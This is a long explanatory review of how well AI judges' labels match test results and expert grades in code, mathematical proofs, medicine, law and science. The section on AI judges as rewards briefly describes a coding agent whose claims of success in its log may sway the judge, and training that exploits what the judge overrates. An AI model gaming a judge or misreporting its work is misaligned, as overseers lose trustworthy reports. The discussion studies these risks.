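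The training and test programs all came from the same three beginners' exercises, so the model could have memorised correct solutions. Fang and colleagues also trained on 300 issues from open-source projects and tested on 300 others from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The untrained model resolved six of the test issues, the model trained with DPO resolved 15, and the one trained with DPO-F+ resolved 20. The difference between 15 and 20 could easily be due to chance, but the improvement from six to 20 probably isn't. Fang and colleagues didn't train a version on test results alone, so it isn't clear how much GPT-4's judgements contributed.

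### An AI judge as the reward

Fang and colleagues' judge labelled all the pairs before training began, but a judge can also score each new answer during training, without a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Extra-Small rate summaries from one to ten, then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 60% chance of a seven and a 40% chance of an eight gives 7.4. Evaluators preferred the model trained on these scores in 60% of comparisons with one whose reward model had learned from the same judge's labels.

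Lee and colleagues suggest that part of the advantage came from avoiding an outdated reward model. A reward model learns from the starting model's answers and may misjudge the very different ones that appear later in training. Having the judge score answers directly avoids this problem, but it gives the model being trained many opportunities to find whatever the judge overrates.

This arrangement is appealing for coding agents because a judge with a rubric could reward clear documentation or a tidy patch, which tests can't do. None of the experiments above trained an agent this way, and success with short summaries is weak evidence that it would work for agents. If the judge also read the agent's log and was swayed by claims of success, as the judge in *R2E-Gym* may have been, training could teach the agent to make such claims more often.

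Requiring patches to pass the tests first, as Fang and colleagues did for their accepted answers, would limit the damage because the judge's score would then affect only patches that pass. An agent could still raise its score by writing documentation the judge likes, and only comparisons by the code's maintainers would show whether that documentation helps them.

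## Do AI labels match expert labels in mathematics?

AI labels match expert labels almost perfectly when the judge only checks a final answer, and fairly well when it decides whether a competition proof passes or fails. They match less well when the judge awards marks or tries to find the step where an argument goes wrong.

Suppose a problem asks for every prime number p for which p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime. A model replies that 3, 5 and 7 are all prime, that no other prime below 100 works, and that the only answer is therefore p = 3. The answer and the first two statements are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the model hasn't ruled out primes above 100. A valid proof would use the fact that one of p, p + 2 and p + 4 is always divisible by 3. If all three are prime, one of them must be 3, and that can only be p.

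A grader who checks only the final answer marks this solution correct, but one who checks the whole proof marks it incorrect. A grader who labels each step accepts the first two statements and rejects the conclusion.

### Checking final answers

Final answers are the easiest to label because the judge can compare them with a reference answer, which takes little mathematical skill. A script can do this for plain numbers, but it may not recognise that "all real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" mean the same thing. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Its verdicts matched those of human graders on 791 of 800 answers to Olympiad problems, all generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. In eight of the nine disagreements, the judge rejected a correct answer.

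Labels based only on the final answer can't detect faulty reasoning, which is common, so a sound solution and a flawed one that reaches the same answer get the same label. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts read solutions that reached the right final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores on final answers alone, but counting only answers with a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

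### Three ways to label a step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so its training data needs a label for every step. People labelled the steps in the PRM800K dataset. The labels in Math-Shepherd, another dataset, come from having a model continue the solution several times from each step and automatically checking how often it reaches the right final answer. A developer can also ask an AI judge whether each step is correct.

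In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on all three kinds of label. They used both existing collections and made a larger one by generating eight continuations from each step and counting the step as correct if any of them reached the right answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then judged the steps of the same solutions to provide the AI labels.

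| Source of the step labels | Samples | Right answers when choosing from eight | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (new collection) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

For the third column, each trained model chose one of eight solutions, and the researchers checked that solution's final answer. All four models did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. This measure also penalises a model for marking down a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, even though a process reward model is supposed to do this.

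The last column comes from ProcessBench, where a model must name the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. Human labels gave the best score with the least data.

Continuations work badly because they measure whether a model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid. A model that continues from "no other prime below 100 works, so 3 is the only answer" will almost always answer 3, so the faulty step counts as correct. Even if a wrong step leads to the right answer only one time in ten, at least one of eight independent continuations will reach it 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and the step will count as correct. On a hard problem, a correct step may have the same one-in-ten success rate, so all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time and the step will count as wrong.

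The results on Olympiad-level problems fit this explanation. The model trained on the new continuation labels recognised 41% of flawless solutions, compared with 97% for AI labels and 87% for human labels. It found the first error in 13% of flawed solutions, compared with 25% for AI labels and 36% for human labels. Training on AI labels therefore produced a lenient model that rarely rejected flawless solutions but missed more errors than the model trained on human labels.

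This doesn't show that people label steps better than every AI judge. The human labels covered different solutions from the AI labels, which may explain some of the gap. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was also not a strong judge, as it itself scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Labels from o1-mini might have closed the gap, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train on them.

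Combining the two automatic methods gave better results. The researchers kept a solution only if the AI judge and the continuations placed the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. Training on this smaller set worked about as well as training on all the AI labels. A seven-billion-parameter model later trained on data filtered this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 from human labels. The two methods make different kinds of mistakes, so their agreement is better evidence that a label is correct than agreement between two similar AI judges would be.

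### Passing or failing a whole proof

A proof has no answer key, so researchers usually take expert grades as the reference. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 graders who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. The graders judged 5,062 proofs by six AI models as correct or incorrect, following written guidelines on how many omissions a correct proof could have. They could also decline to grade a proof or mark their verdict as uncertain.

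Two graders marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their errors were independent, each was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one grader overlooked an error, so clearer guidelines wouldn't have prevented them.

The researchers then tested AI judges on 292 proofs, 36% of which were correct.

| Judge | Agreement with the human label, one verdict | Majority of five verdicts |
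|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

GPT-5 agreed with the graders about as often as they agreed with one another. If its errors are independent of theirs, its 89.3% agreement implies an accuracy of about 94%, close to the graders' 95%. GPT-4.1 scored below the 64% that a judge would get by rejecting every proof.

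The graders had some help from AI, which complicates the comparison. After the first several hundred proofs, they saw a list of possible problems written by o4-mini, without a verdict. Their agreement with o4-mini's verdicts did not change significantly afterwards, which suggests the lists didn't bias them towards those verdicts. But two graders who relied on the same list might both have missed an error that it left out, and their agreement would then overstate their accuracy.

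Judges were also less reliable on their own proofs, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was on its own code. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and did better on proofs by the other three models in the comparison.

Newer judges have agreed with experts at similar rates on harder material. IMO-GradingBench, by Luong and colleagues, contains 1,000 AI-written proofs that experts graded from 0 to 7. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) counted a grade of 6 or 7 as a pass and gave each judge a reference solution. On 200 of the proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts' pass-or-fail verdict 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. Two much cheaper open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 85.1% and 88.1% over four runs. GPT-OSS-120B cost about a sixth of a cent per proof, a hundredth of the price of Claude Opus 4.7.

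Rejecting every proof would have scored 71.5% on this sample, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Grayzel had only one human grade per proof, so it isn't clear how often a second expert would have agreed with that grade.

The reference solution may explain why the cheap judges did so well. Grayzel cites another 2026 study in which cheap judges without a reference solution were about 10% less accurate than leading models. But Dekoninck and colleagues found that adding the official solution changed their judges' accuracy by less than five percentage points, and sometimes lowered it.

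### Do AI judges accept too many bad proofs?

Many AI labels match expert labels in mathematics, but how often they match varies with the judge and the kind of mathematics. The table shows Grayzel's results for all 1,000 proofs, converted to counts. Human graders failed 659 of the proofs and passed 341.

| Judge or rule | Failed proofs that it accepted | Passed proofs that it rejected |
|---|---|---|
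| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 183 | 16 |
| Majority of the three | 107 | 30 |
| All three must accept | 45 | 76 |

Gemma accepted more than a quarter of the bad proofs, while DeepSeek's false acceptances and false rejections were about equally common. Compared with a majority vote, requiring all three models to accept a proof cut false acceptances by more than half but more than doubled false rejections. Human graders had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three accepted. A company that wants good proofs for training would probably choose the stricter rule, because it can generate more proofs to replace the good ones the rule rejects.

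*QEDBENCH* (2026) compared seven AI judges with experts on university-level proofs. The judges were much too lenient in combinatorics, but too harsh on contour integration, a standard technique for integrating complex functions. The judges penalised solutions for omitting familiar steps, but the experts accepted these omissions. *QEDBENCH* also cites a 2025 study in which AI judges recognised more than 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

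An AI judge can match experts' average pass rate and still mislabel individual answers. In *GTBench* (2026), a set of graph theory problems, the AI judge passed 82% of GPT-5's answers to one group of proof questions and human experts passed 81%. But across the benchmark, agreement between individual experts and the judge was only moderate to substantial. On one topic, the experts attributed the errors in answers to hallucination, while the judge attributed them to the choice of algorithm, perhaps because it had trouble spotting subtle mistakes in definitions.

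### Awarding marks

AI judges do worse when they have to give partial credit. Luong and colleagues asked five models to sort the proofs in IMO-GradingBench into four categories, from incorrect to fully correct, without giving them a reference solution. The best model, o3, chose the same category as the experts 54.0% of the time. The categories were about equally common, so random guesses would have matched the experts about 25% of the time.

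The same researchers built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it reference solutions and marking guidelines. It scored 14 models on two sets of 30 problems, and its average scores correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 and 0.93. This is compatible with o3's 54.0%, partly because averaging reduces random errors. If a grader is typically off by two marks on one proof and its errors are independent, its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by only about 0.4 (2/√30). The averages can therefore rank models well even if many individual grades are wrong, but a preference label depends on the grades of just two proofs, whose errors are not averaged out.

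Experts also often disagree on exact marks. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors meant to lower the mark by a set amount. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark to only 58% of the solutions, but were within one mark of each other on 85%. Their weighted kappa was 0.76, higher than that of any of the 20 models tested.

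The size of the experts' lead is uncertain because there were only six problems. The inserted errors may also differ from those models make on their own. Still, the result fits the pattern in IMO-GradingBench. A judge can be good at telling a valid proof from an invalid one and much worse at deciding whether to deduct one mark or four for a gap.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the models' grading without retraining them. In their method, a model writes an argument for each mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair those arguments are, with more checks for the marks that still look plausible. This raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between graders, by 26.4% over an earlier grading method.

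### Replacing the experts during training

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used expert labels to train an AI judge and then let it take over the labelling. Experts scored AI-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge, which the researchers call a verifier, learned to predict these scores, with a reward of

1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

A verifier that correctly scores a faulty proof 0 gets this reward in full, even if the fault it reports doesn't exist. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used those scores to train a second judge that checks whether each reported fault is real.

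To label a new proof, the verifier analyses it many times and the second judge checks any faults it reports. If the second judge confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

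The trained model's performance is better evidence. Experts gave its best proofs for the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, 118 out of 120 points, while the top human contestant scored 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. AI labels were evidently good enough to train a very strong model, although the researchers had first trained the verifier on experts' labels. They didn't train a second model on expert labels throughout, so the result doesn't show whether those would have worked better.

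The proof of every solved problem had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. Repeating the checks works well against errors that the verifier sometimes detects, but it doesn't help with errors that the verifier can't recognise. If the verifier misses an error nine times in ten, and the checks are independent, the error passes all 64 only about once in 850 attempts.

That risk is greater in research-level mathematics, where few people can correct the verifier. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said its answers to ten research problems were hard to verify without expert review. Several benchmarks still rely on AI judges. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Flash the known proof for comparison and accepts a new proof in theoretical computer science if at least three of the model's four verdicts are favourable. For *TCSAlgBench* (2026), one author checked ten proofs by GPT-5.5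 that the benchmark's AI verifier had accepted, and all ten were correct. With so few proofs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted proofs that are wrong extends to about 31%. The check also doesn't measure how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write a theorem and its proof as code. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A proof with no gaps that passes this check shows that the theorem, as written in Lean, is true in every case it covers, unless the checker has a bug or someone has added a false axiom.

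But Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one its author meant. Suppose someone formalises the problem about primes and types p + 3 instead of p + 4. The theorem now states that if p, p + 2 and p + 3 are all prime, then p = 3. No such p exists, because p and p + 3 can both be prime only if p = 2, and then p + 2 is 4. A statement about every member of an empty set is true, so Lean would accept a proof of this theorem, or of one that concluded p = 5 instead. An expert has to read the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, before anyone can treat Lean's acceptance of a proof as a label for the original problem.

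A failed check is also weak evidence against an ordinary written proof, since the argument may be sound but hard to translate into Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues report that in 2025 the best formal model in their comparison solved less than 19% of the university competition problems in PutnamBench, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of the ones they tested. Labelling only by Lean would have rejected most of those correct proofs.

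Formalisation has since become much easier. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions by its Astra model to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had complete Lean proofs. According to the announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model formalised the arguments itself. Lean labels therefore take less work to produce, but an AI model may write both the formal statement and its proof, so a person needs to check that the statement is right.

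### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, produced when OpenAI evaluated an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs have formal versions in Lean, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formalisation.

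Mistakes came to light within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error in one also affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but the true error rate may be higher because experts need far longer than a day to read hundreds of research papers.

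Lean can catch only some of these faults. A sign error that breaks an argument would stop the formal proof from passing. An unnecessarily strong hypothesis might not, because the resulting theorem, though weaker, could still have a valid proof. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or a citation is accurate.

Asking another AI model about the manuscripts without formal proofs is quick, but its answer is weak evidence of whether they are correct. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about the release, called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Without a formal proof or an expert's verdict, nobody can tell whether the model found a real error or rejected a correct proof that it couldn't follow.

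A verified proof can still be hard to learn from. The same article quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lean can't distinguish such a proof from one that explains why the theorem is true, just as tests can't show which of two working programs is more readable. None of the experiments above tested whether an AI judge would choose the clearer proof.

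## Do AI labels match expert labels in medicine, law, science and other professional work?

Researchers who study AI judges in fields such as medicine and law have to use experts' judgements as the reference, because no test suite or proof checker can settle whether a diet suits a patient or a memo gives sound legal advice. Experts often disagree, but when AI judges choose the better of two whole answers, they usually agree with experts even less often than the experts agree with one another. If experts write down what a good answer must contain, the judge only has to check for those points. This may bring its verdicts closer to the experts' own, but most of the evidence comes from comparing different studies.

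### Choosing between two whole answers

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 requests in their own field. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote for one of two AI-written answers with citations. They then tested how well AI judges could predict 2,000 of those votes.

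*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, spending an average of over an hour on each comparison. The researchers also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

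| Field | AI judge | AI-expert agreement | Expert-expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | GPT-4 | 64% | 75% |
| Mental health | GPT-4 | 60% | 72% |
| Scientific literature | o3 | 65.1% | 82% |
| Professional tasks | Grader based on GPT-5 | 65.7% | 70.8% |

The figures for dietetics and mental health are very imprecise. GPT-4's scores on overall preference are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with counting each of the 25 pairs once, probably against the experts' majority choice. If so, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 64% would run from about 45% to 80%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, which would be one pair.

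If GPT-4's score measures agreement with the majority, the table understates how far the model falls short, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. Two dietitians who agree 75% of the time would each match the majority on roughly 75–85% of pairs, depending on how their disagreements are spread.

The *SciArena* result is more precise, with a margin of error of about two points. To measure how often experts agree with each other, Zhao and colleagues had a second expert from a closely related field judge 400 pairs. This was a different sample and may have included ties, so the 17-point gap is approximate. Expert mistakes explain little of the gap. If one answer in every pair is better and the experts' errors are independent, 82% agreement implies that each expert is right 90% of the time. A perfect judge would then match 90% of the votes, and o3, which matched 65.1%, would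 be right about 69% of the time. GPT-5, a newer model, scored 63.2% at its high reasoning setting.

OpenAI's grader came closest to the experts. Its score for each comparison is

1 − |H − A|

where H is the expert's verdict and A is the grader's, with 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Coin flips would average 50%, so the grader got about three-quarters as far above chance as a second expert did. But the average hides a weakness that matters to a company comparing its best models. Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's, and the grader matched experts less well on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with models' tendency to favour their own answers, and do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

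### What the judges missed

Szymanski and colleagues also asked the experts and GPT-4 to explain their choices. The experts often objected to harms that GPT-4 did not mention. One psychologist rejected an answer that suggested a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, because patients can become attached to a wrong diagnosis. A dietitian thought an answer for someone with diabetes should have focused on the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4's explanations mostly repeated details from the request or the answers, whereas the experts added knowledge from their own work.

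Omissions are hard to spot because nothing in the text points to them. One psychologist worried that parents reading an answer about a therapy would think they should carry out the activities themselves, because the answer did not direct them to a professional. GPT-4 generally favoured answers that recommended seeing a professional, so it detected some omissions of this kind, but it more often missed gaps in the information itself.

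GPT-4 also tended to treat detailed answers as clear ones. The experts valued detail that taught the client something, but they often preferred a short answer in plain words. One psychologist pointed out that a long list of symptoms could cause needless worry in a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A judge can therefore mistake a fluent, thorough answer for an expert one even when it is wrong for the person who asked.

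AI judges may make other mistakes because they lack information or tools. In *SciArena*, researchers tended to prefer answers whose citations supported their claims, and to mark down answers with irrelevant or contradictory citations. The AI judges saw the question and the two answers but not the cited papers, so they could check citations only against what they had learned in training. OpenAI's grader had no internet access, could run only Python code and lacked some fonts, which changed how certain documents looked. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because of such limits. Better tools could fix these problems without a better model.

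Checking an AI judge against people without training may not reveal its mistakes. Szymanski and colleagues gave the same pairs to ten lay users per field, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. That is only four or five more pairs than with the experts, so the comparison needs repeating with more requests. But a company that had checked GPT-4 against these lay users would have seen good agreement and no sign that experts disagreed with it.

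### Writing the expertise into a checklist

A rubric can give the judge some of the knowledge it lacks. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, with about 15 to 60 criteria for each. One task is to write a memo about an organisation that raises money for vaccination on the capital markets. One criterion is that the memo says a breach of the organisation's liquidity policy could harm its credit rating. It takes financial expertise to know that the memo should include this point, but checking whether it does mostly takes careful reading. The judge receives one criterion and the answer, without the original request, and replies yes or no.

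The researchers measured the judges by Macro-F1. For the verdict "yes", precision (P) is the share of the judge's yeses that the expert also gave, and recall (R) is the share of the expert's yeses that the judge found. They combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages this score across "yes" and "no" verdicts, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 79.2%, with scores ranging from 70.2% in chemistry to 87.3% in physics. GPT-5 reached 78.3% at its high reasoning setting.

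Experts did much better. Two more people with the same expertise re-marked 1,127 of the items, and the experts' Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.912. If about half the correct verdicts are "yes", two experts agreed roughly 96% of the time, and a judge with a Macro-F1 of 79% would have a kappa of only about 0.58.

*PaperBench* (2025) applied the same approach to machine-learning research. AI agents tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide success into 8,316 requirements, each of which an expert could check in under 15 minutes. To test the AI judges, the researchers graded attempts at five papers themselves and used their grades as the correct answers. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.73, o3-mini 0.83 and o1 0.84, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. The researchers chose o3-mini because it cost $66 per paper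 while o1 cost $830, but they still considered it less accurate than an expert. It also read only the ten files it had ranked as most relevant, so it could miss a requirement that the agent had met elsewhere.

A judge's accuracy on single criteria can differ from its accuracy on preference labels. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally important criteria, of which answer A meets 20 and answer B meets 15. A judge that gets 80% of its verdicts right, with independent errors, will mark A as meeting 18 on average (16 correctly and two by mistake) and B as meeting 15. A's lead therefore shrinks from five to three on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. The judge would label A the better answer about 83% of the time. If A met only 17 criteria, that would fall to about 65%.

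A checklist also covers only what its author foresaw. A criterion such as "Tells the patient to see a doctor" lets a judge check whether an answer left that advice out. But an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a supplement nobody expected it to mention may still meet every criterion.

### Medicine

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, made this approach prominent in medicine. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the benchmark, which has 5,000 health conversations and rubrics written by physicians. An AI grader marks models' answers against the physicians' criteria.

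Physicians can still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 81.8% of the variation in their verdicts was specific to the individual case. Differences between physicians or specialties explained little. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied, but no higher when the medical question itself was ambiguous. Supplying that information might therefore make the labels more consistent, but only slightly, because this factor explained about 3% of the variation.

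*ClinConsensus* (2026) shows that the choice of physicians affects an AI judge's score. It compared AI judges with two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts about answers to Chinese medical cases. One group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, who are still in training, and the other had 45 physicians who were more senior. GPT-5.1's Macro-F1 was 77.9% against the mostly junior group and 73.8% against the senior one. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 78.2% and 77.1%.

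How well the physicians agreed also depended on which model had written the answers. For the three models with the most agreement, 5–7% of cases fell below a Macro-F1 of 60%, compared with 28–29% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The level of agreement between experts on one model's answers therefore may not hold for another's.

Some other results from 2026 may be weaker than they look. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 verdicts. All the answers came from one model, GLM-5, and if most of them met most criteria, a judge could reach high agreement largely by marking every criterion as met. *MedRealMM* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 each agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as with one another. But AI judges often share mistakes, so agreement between them is a poorer baseline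 than agreement between physicians. The physicians were also more willing than the judges to accept that an answer met a desirable criterion.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews less favourable evidence. In one comparison with clinicians, the best of five AI judges reproduced human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little. In another, ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators on the same real cases. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because an average could hide poor performance on some of them. For example, a judge might reliably identify whether an answer names a drug but not whether the drug is safe for that patient.

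### Law

The strongest result for AI judges in law comes from *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams. Three legal experts and an ensemble of AI judges marked 50 answers to open questions. For each expert in turn, the researchers tested whether that expert or the ensemble came closer to the average mark of the other two experts. For example, if the other two gave an answer six and eight points, the target would be seven, and an ensemble mark of 6.5 would be closer than an expert's mark of five.

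The ensemble was closer to the target than the expert it replaced on 36, 34 or 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert. This is a fair comparison because both had the same target. However, combining several judges' marks removes some of their random errors, an advantage that an expert marking alone doesn't have. The result supports replacing one of these experts with the ensemble, but doesn't show that any single model marks as well as an expert.

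The experts also set a fairly low standard for an AI judge to meet, since their own marks differed by an average of 1.95 points and their weighted kappa was 0.49. Lawyers can agree more closely. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed Greek lawyers gave separate marks for facts, cited articles and analysis on bar exam questions, and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74. The two agreement measures aren't strictly comparable, but a judge good enough to replace an expert in *LEXam* might not be good enough in *GreekBarBench*.

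Newer AI judges had mixed results in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases. Three annotators and three AI judges checked whether AI-written analyses contained each expected step of legal reasoning, and rated how well they did so on a scale of one to five.

| Judge | Agreement on whether a step is present | Correlation on comprehensiveness | Correlation on conciseness |
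|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The high agreement on whether steps were present is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 can tell when a step is missing. The annotators agreed with one another 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14, which implies that they marked about 98% of the steps as present. A judge that always replied "present" would therefore have done about as well as GPT-5.5.

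The low correlations don't prove that the AI judges were bad either. The annotators' ratings were usually within one point of each other, but their chance-corrected agreement was close to zero (0.09 for comprehensiveness and 0.11 for conciseness), which the researchers attribute to the narrow range of ratings. When nearly every analysis gets a similar rating, small differences of opinion determine the order, which neither people nor AI judges can predict well. A useful test would need to include analyses that leave out important steps.

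In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four AI judges, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced almost identical rankings of models on magistrate-level legal tasks. Replacing one judge with another would therefore hardly change the ranking, but the agreement between AI judges does not show that a magistrate would agree with them.

### Do expert criteria make judges more accurate?

The studies don't consistently show that AI judges match experts better when they check answers against criteria than when they compare whole answers. Judges agreed with experts on 60–66% of whole-answer comparisons in the first table, while the judges described above had F1 scores of 73–84% on medical, scientific and business criteria. However, these numbers use different measures, and the studies also differ in their experts, judges and answers. The gap between judges and experts is a better comparison. It was about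 five points for OpenAI's whole-answer grader, but large both in *SciArena*, where judges compared whole answers, and in *ProfBench*, where they checked criteria.

Written criteria can make the experts agree more too. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts first rated the correctness of whole answers on a five-point scale, then judged small, separate points within them. Agreement between reviewers rose by 11%. Criteria could therefore make an AI judge more accurate without bringing it closer to the experts' level of agreement with each other.

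*ResearchQA* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect. It pairs research questions from 75 fields with rubrics taken from published survey articles. AI judges predicted which of two answers experts would prefer, once with the rubric and once without it. Every judge agreed more with the experts when it had the rubric, although the experts' 84% agreement with one another remained the target. Since the judges and answers stayed the same, the rubrics probably caused the improvement. But experts had not written those rubrics for the task, so the study tests whether having criteria helps, without testing whether it helps to have an expert write them.

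The rubrics could have helped by narrowing the question or by giving the judge facts from the survey articles. Szymanski and colleagues tested something closer to narrowing alone, by asking which answer was clearer, more accurate or more personal. These questions supplied no medical knowledge. GPT-4's agreement with the experts on them ranged from 55% to 80%, with no consistent gain over its agreement on overall preference. With only about ten comparisons for each kind of question, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a criterion helps most when it contains knowledge the judge lacks. (In code review, naming the property to compare did help some judges, which had been trained to expect it.)

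In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI judges and three experts per item assessed 100 pairs of research plans, both by overall preference and against individual criteria. On overall preference, GPT-5 Thinking agreed with the expert majority 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. A majority vote of three AI judges did worse, at 69.2%. On individual criteria, the judges agreed with 89–98% of the experts' "not met" verdicts, but they were also stricter overall, probably because they gave less credit to plans that partly met a criterion. That strictness might matter little when comparing two plans if it lowers both scores equally.

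Who writes the criteria may matter less when the answers are close in quality. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) ranked the same outputs of a clinical AI system using rubrics written by clinicians and by AI models, then compared the rankings by Kendall's tau. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that two rankings put 75% of pairs in the same order. In the first four experiments, median tau was 0.47–0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34–0.44 between a clinician's and an AI model's. In the last three, it was 0.38–0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.42–0.46 between a clinician's and an AI model's. The gap closed partly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with one another once the outputs had more similar scores.

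Clarifying a rubric without consulting experts may only make AI judges more consistent. When *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the wording of existing rubrics without using human labels, AI judges agreed more with one another but no more with people. For example, a vague criterion such as "gives appropriate safety advice" can be made precise enough for every judge to apply it the same way, but with a definition that no physician would accept.

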